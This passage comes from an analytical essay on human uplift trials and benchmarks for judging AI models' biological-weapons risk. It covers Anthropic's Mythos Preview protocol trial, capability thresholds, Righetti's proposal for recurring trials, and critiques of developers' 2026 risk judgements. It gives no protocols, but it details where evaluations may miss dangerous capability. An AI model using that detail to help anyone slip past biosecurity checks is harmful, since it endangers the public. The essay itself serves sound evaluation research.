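The card's text doesn't give the number of critical failures in the internet-only group, but it describes the Mythos Preview group's protocols as significantly better. Some citations of this trial give its size as 33, but that includes five runs in which the model worked without a human user, so only 28 people took part in the four main groups. The same citations give average scores of 0.64 with the model and 0.37 without. The card's text gives neither score, and a comparison group of six people is small for such precise figures.

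No participant produced a complete protocol. The best protocol written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, as did the best one written with Opus 4.6.

If the 18 points were independent tests (they aren't, so these figures are only illustrative), a writer who averaged 4.3 failures would pass each point 76% of the time but produce a flawless protocol less than 1% of the time. Passing each point 90% of the time would raise the chance of a flawless protocol to 15%, and 95% would raise it to 40%. Flawless protocols could therefore stay absent through several generations of models and then quickly become common. The average number of failures would fall well before that, so it is the better warning sign.

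Anthropic set thresholds in advance for what would count as notable capability. These thresholds show how far benchmark results and interactive evaluations can diverge for a single model.

| Evidence | Anthropic's mark | Mythos Preview's result |
|---|---|---|
| VCT | At least 22.1% | 57.4% |
| Two long virology tasks for agents | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.94 |
| Experts' ratings of uplift (0 to 4) | Median of 2 or more | 2 |
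| Protocol trial | Average below 1.8 critical failures | 4.3 |

The model scored 35 points above Anthropic's threshold on VCT, but biologists using it in the trial had more than twice as many critical failures as Anthropic's threshold there allowed. The results differ partly because the VCT threshold, matching the average virologist, is much easier to meet than the trial's, which required a nearly flawless protocol. But a company that ran only the benchmarks would not have known that trained biologists using its model still wrote protocols that would fail.

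The trial also gives a little evidence on whether benchmarks rank models correctly, because separate groups used different models. Mythos Preview scored nine points higher on VCT than Opus 4.6, and the people using it had fewer critical failures. But the Opus 4.5 group had fewer failures than the Opus 4.6 group, although the two models have almost the same VCT score. The Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, which may explain the difference. Because the trial included few people, few models and no novices, it is weak evidence that benchmarks rank models correctly.

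### Results that arrive too late

Developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, according to Righetti's METR post. A trial like Active Site's takes longer than that, and by the time its results appear, the company has usually released a newer model.

Righetti proposes two trials a year in response to this objection. Suppose researchers run a trial in January with a model that scores 50% on a benchmark, and find that novices gain three percentage points. In March, the company finishes a new model that scores 52%. It can reasonably assume the January result still applies. If the new model scores 75% instead, the company should treat the January result as out of date and keep strict safeguards in place until the July trial.

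Under Righetti's plan, a benchmark only has to show when a model has changed enough to make the last trial unreliable, which is easier than forecasting uplift. VCT may still fail to show this, because the leading models' scores are so close together and the test doesn't cover vague questions. A model could become much more useful to beginners without its VCT score rising enough to prompt a new trial. The plan therefore needs benchmarks on which scores can still rise, and replaying real novices' messages to each new model would cover some of what VCT misses.

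Funding two trials a year looks easier than keeping to that schedule. At Active Site's price, they would cost $3.8 million, and Righetti suggests that AI companies could pool the cost or that government AI safety institutes could run the trials. But unless preparation becomes much quicker than it was for the first trial, a trial every six months would require several teams with overlapping projects. The premise that trials are affordable at a useful frequency is plausible, but nobody has yet shown it in practice.

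Righetti also limits his proposal to releases that a company can meaningfully reverse. If the July trial finds that the March model helps novices too much, a company can tighten the safeguards if it runs the model on its own servers, but not if the model is open-weight and people have already downloaded it. He adds that the plan fails if too much is at stake between trials or the trials are too far apart.

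Even if a release is reversible, tightening safeguards later can't undo what people have already learned from the model. Righetti thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely, but how likely misuse is to succeed depends partly on uplift, which the trial has yet to measure. Starting with strict safeguards and loosening them after a reassuring trial would avoid relying on the assumption that misuse is unlikely. It would also fit his advice that companies develop safeguards before a trial shows they need them. The filters for dangerous biology probably took months to build, and using them early helps developers learn to block fewer innocent requests.

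### Participants who use the models badly

A trial that finds no gain might understate the risk, because its participants may have used the models badly. Righetti accepts this and concludes that trials can't be the only basis for assessing risk. He recommends publishing the methods in enough detail for policymakers to interpret the results, and registering forecasts beforehand for comparison.

This objection is an argument for using both kinds of evidence. A model's standalone score on a task gives a rough idea of how much better its users could do with the same model. On VCT, for example, o3 alone scored about 16 points higher than novices with models, so better use of the same models might have added roughly that much. If users and the model alone both do badly on a task, that is more reassuring than either result on its own.

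Anthropic used its five agent runs with Mythos Preview to test whether a model with more tools and no human user would do better than the participants had. The agents averaged 4.0 critical failures and the participants 4.3, so the typical participant seems to have used most of the model's ability. The agents' scores fell between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of the human group.

The best participant, however, had two critical failures, fewer than any of the five agent runs, which had three to five each. This is a second case in which a person with a model outperformed the model alone, though five runs are too few to show the best an agent could do.

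No such check exists for the work at the bench, because a standalone model can't culture cells for comparison.

### Novices or trained people

Some critics think trials should study trained people instead of novices. Someone with laboratory experience knows what to ask and can spot a bad answer, so trained people may benefit from a new model well before beginners do. If companies wait for novices to succeed, they could miss a period in which the model was already dangerous when trained people used it. In OpenAI's GPT-4 trial, experts gained more than students, which is consistent with this concern, although the trial's overall result was not statistically significant.

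Anthropic reports that several experts who tested Mythos Preview independently concluded that the model helps most where the user knows least. One expert warned that this might be an illusion, because people have trouble recognising errors outside their own field. Even if a novice does gain more knowledge from the model than a specialist, the specialist may need only one missing piece of knowledge to finish a project.

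The risk a model adds also depends on how many people it helps. Suppose novices outnumber specialists by a thousand to one, and people in both groups are equally likely to want to cause harm. A model that raises each specialist's chance of success by ten percentage points then adds as much risk as one that raises each novice's chance by a hundredth of a point. No trial could detect a gain that small among novices. The calculation assumes that everyone with harmful aims makes an attempt and that success is equally destructive in both groups, but it shows why a small effect on novices can't be dismissed just because specialists gain more.

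Novice and specialist trials therefore measure different things, and Active Site and Righetti both want specialist trials as well. Righetti expects these to be much harder to run, because teams of experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define, whereas the outcome of an established procedure is fairly easy to check. He wants researchers to start piloting designs now, before they urgently need the results.

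Anthropic's 2026 protocol trial used PhD-level biologists, although one of the company's two biological thresholds concerns people with only basic technical training. If trained biologists can't write a workable protocol with a model's help, people with less training probably can't either. But if the biologists had succeeded, that would have been only weak evidence that beginners could too.

### Whether trials teach dangerous skills

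A laboratory trial gives participants weeks of practice in techniques that someone could misuse. Active Site used materials that reviewers had assessed as low-risk, required biosafety training, and had safety officers watch participants throughout. Many biology students learn the same techniques, so giving 153 more people some practice in cell culture hardly changes the number who could do this work.

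That answer is weaker for trials in which capable people plan something harmful. In another Anthropic test of Mythos Preview, ten PhD-level biologists spent up to 16 hours each writing detailed plans for a biological catastrophe, using a version of the model without its usual safeguards. Organisers can vet the participants and keep the documents secure, but a good plan from such a test would still be dangerous.

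Evaluators can replace the dangerous subject with a safer one of similar difficulty. A later Anthropic exercise included scenarios about rare earths and about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and both look like such substitutes. Results from a substitute may not carry over to the dangerous subject. Even so, a trial with dangerous content is worth running only if a safer substitute couldn't give the company enough evidence to make its decision.

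### How developers used the evidence in 2026

Few developers run uplift trials of their own. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compares seven companies and lists one trial by Anthropic and none by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. The list evidently isn't a full history, because OpenAI published its GPT-4 trial in 2024. Companies can also pay for trials that others run, as the Frontier Model Forum did when it helped fund Active Site.

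OpenAI relied on written tests when it decided to treat GPT-6 Astra as High in biology, and did not wait for laboratory trials with people.

Anthropic has two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 covers help with known weapons for people with basic technical backgrounds. CB-2 covers help for stronger groups, such as teams backed by experts, with weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes like COVID-19.

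On CB-1, Anthropic combines both kinds of evidence and errs on the side of caution. It released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 under stricter safeguards because, after human trials and automated tests, it could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help. Anthropic found it hard to be confident either way about Mythos Preview. The benchmarks and experts' ratings suggested that the model gave useful help, but the protocol trial did not reach its threshold. Anthropic applied strong filters anyway. A trial with novices could make this judgement more accurate, but it would probably have to find very little uplift before Anthropic loosened its safeguards.

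The CB-2 judgement depends much more on people. Experts gave Mythos Preview's help a median rating of 2 out of 4, and none gave it a 4. Anthropic needed a 4 from at least a third of them to see a meaningful sign of CB-2. In the test with ten biologists, no plan was both highly dependent on the model's help and likely to succeed. The card describes no comparison group for that test, so it measured what people could produce with the model and relied on graders to estimate how much the model contributed.

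In June 2026, Anthropic still judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, Anthropic reached the same verdict on Claude Opus 5.5, partly because it found that the model had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold.

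*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with Anthropic's decision but objects that it relies too heavily on slow, subjective judgements from possibly fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing help with chemical weapons. The outside reviewers want more experts, assessments by outside organisations, and new automated tests of the steps that hold attackers back. They also suspect that one automated test understated the model's ability, because they estimate that the human comparison group had two to ten times the model's resources.

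Their criticism is a reason to keep benchmarks, one that advocates of trials tend to neglect. A handful of experts can disagree or miss something, and their ratings are hard to compare across models. An automated test with a clear scoring rule doesn't have those problems, and a company can repeat it when there is no time to gather a panel.

Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.2 in November again relied on human judgement. According to system card passages quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* by the blogger thezvi, graders estimated that reproducing participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Most participants thought they could not have finished within the 16 hours without it. Yet no report, for this model or any earlier one, scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

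The estimates of time saved are opinions, and checking them would require a control arm. If they are roughly right, Mythos 5.2 saves trained people a lot of time but does not yet give them a plan that would work. Whether that counts as large uplift depends on whether one measures speed or success.

thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 has not reached CB-2, but asks what result would have persuaded Anthropic that it had. For Mythos Preview, the company had at least published some marks in advance, such as the share of experts who would have to give the top rating. A feasibility score of 3 out of 10 is hard to use in the same way unless the company also decides, before the next model arrives, whether a 5 or a 7 would change its mind.
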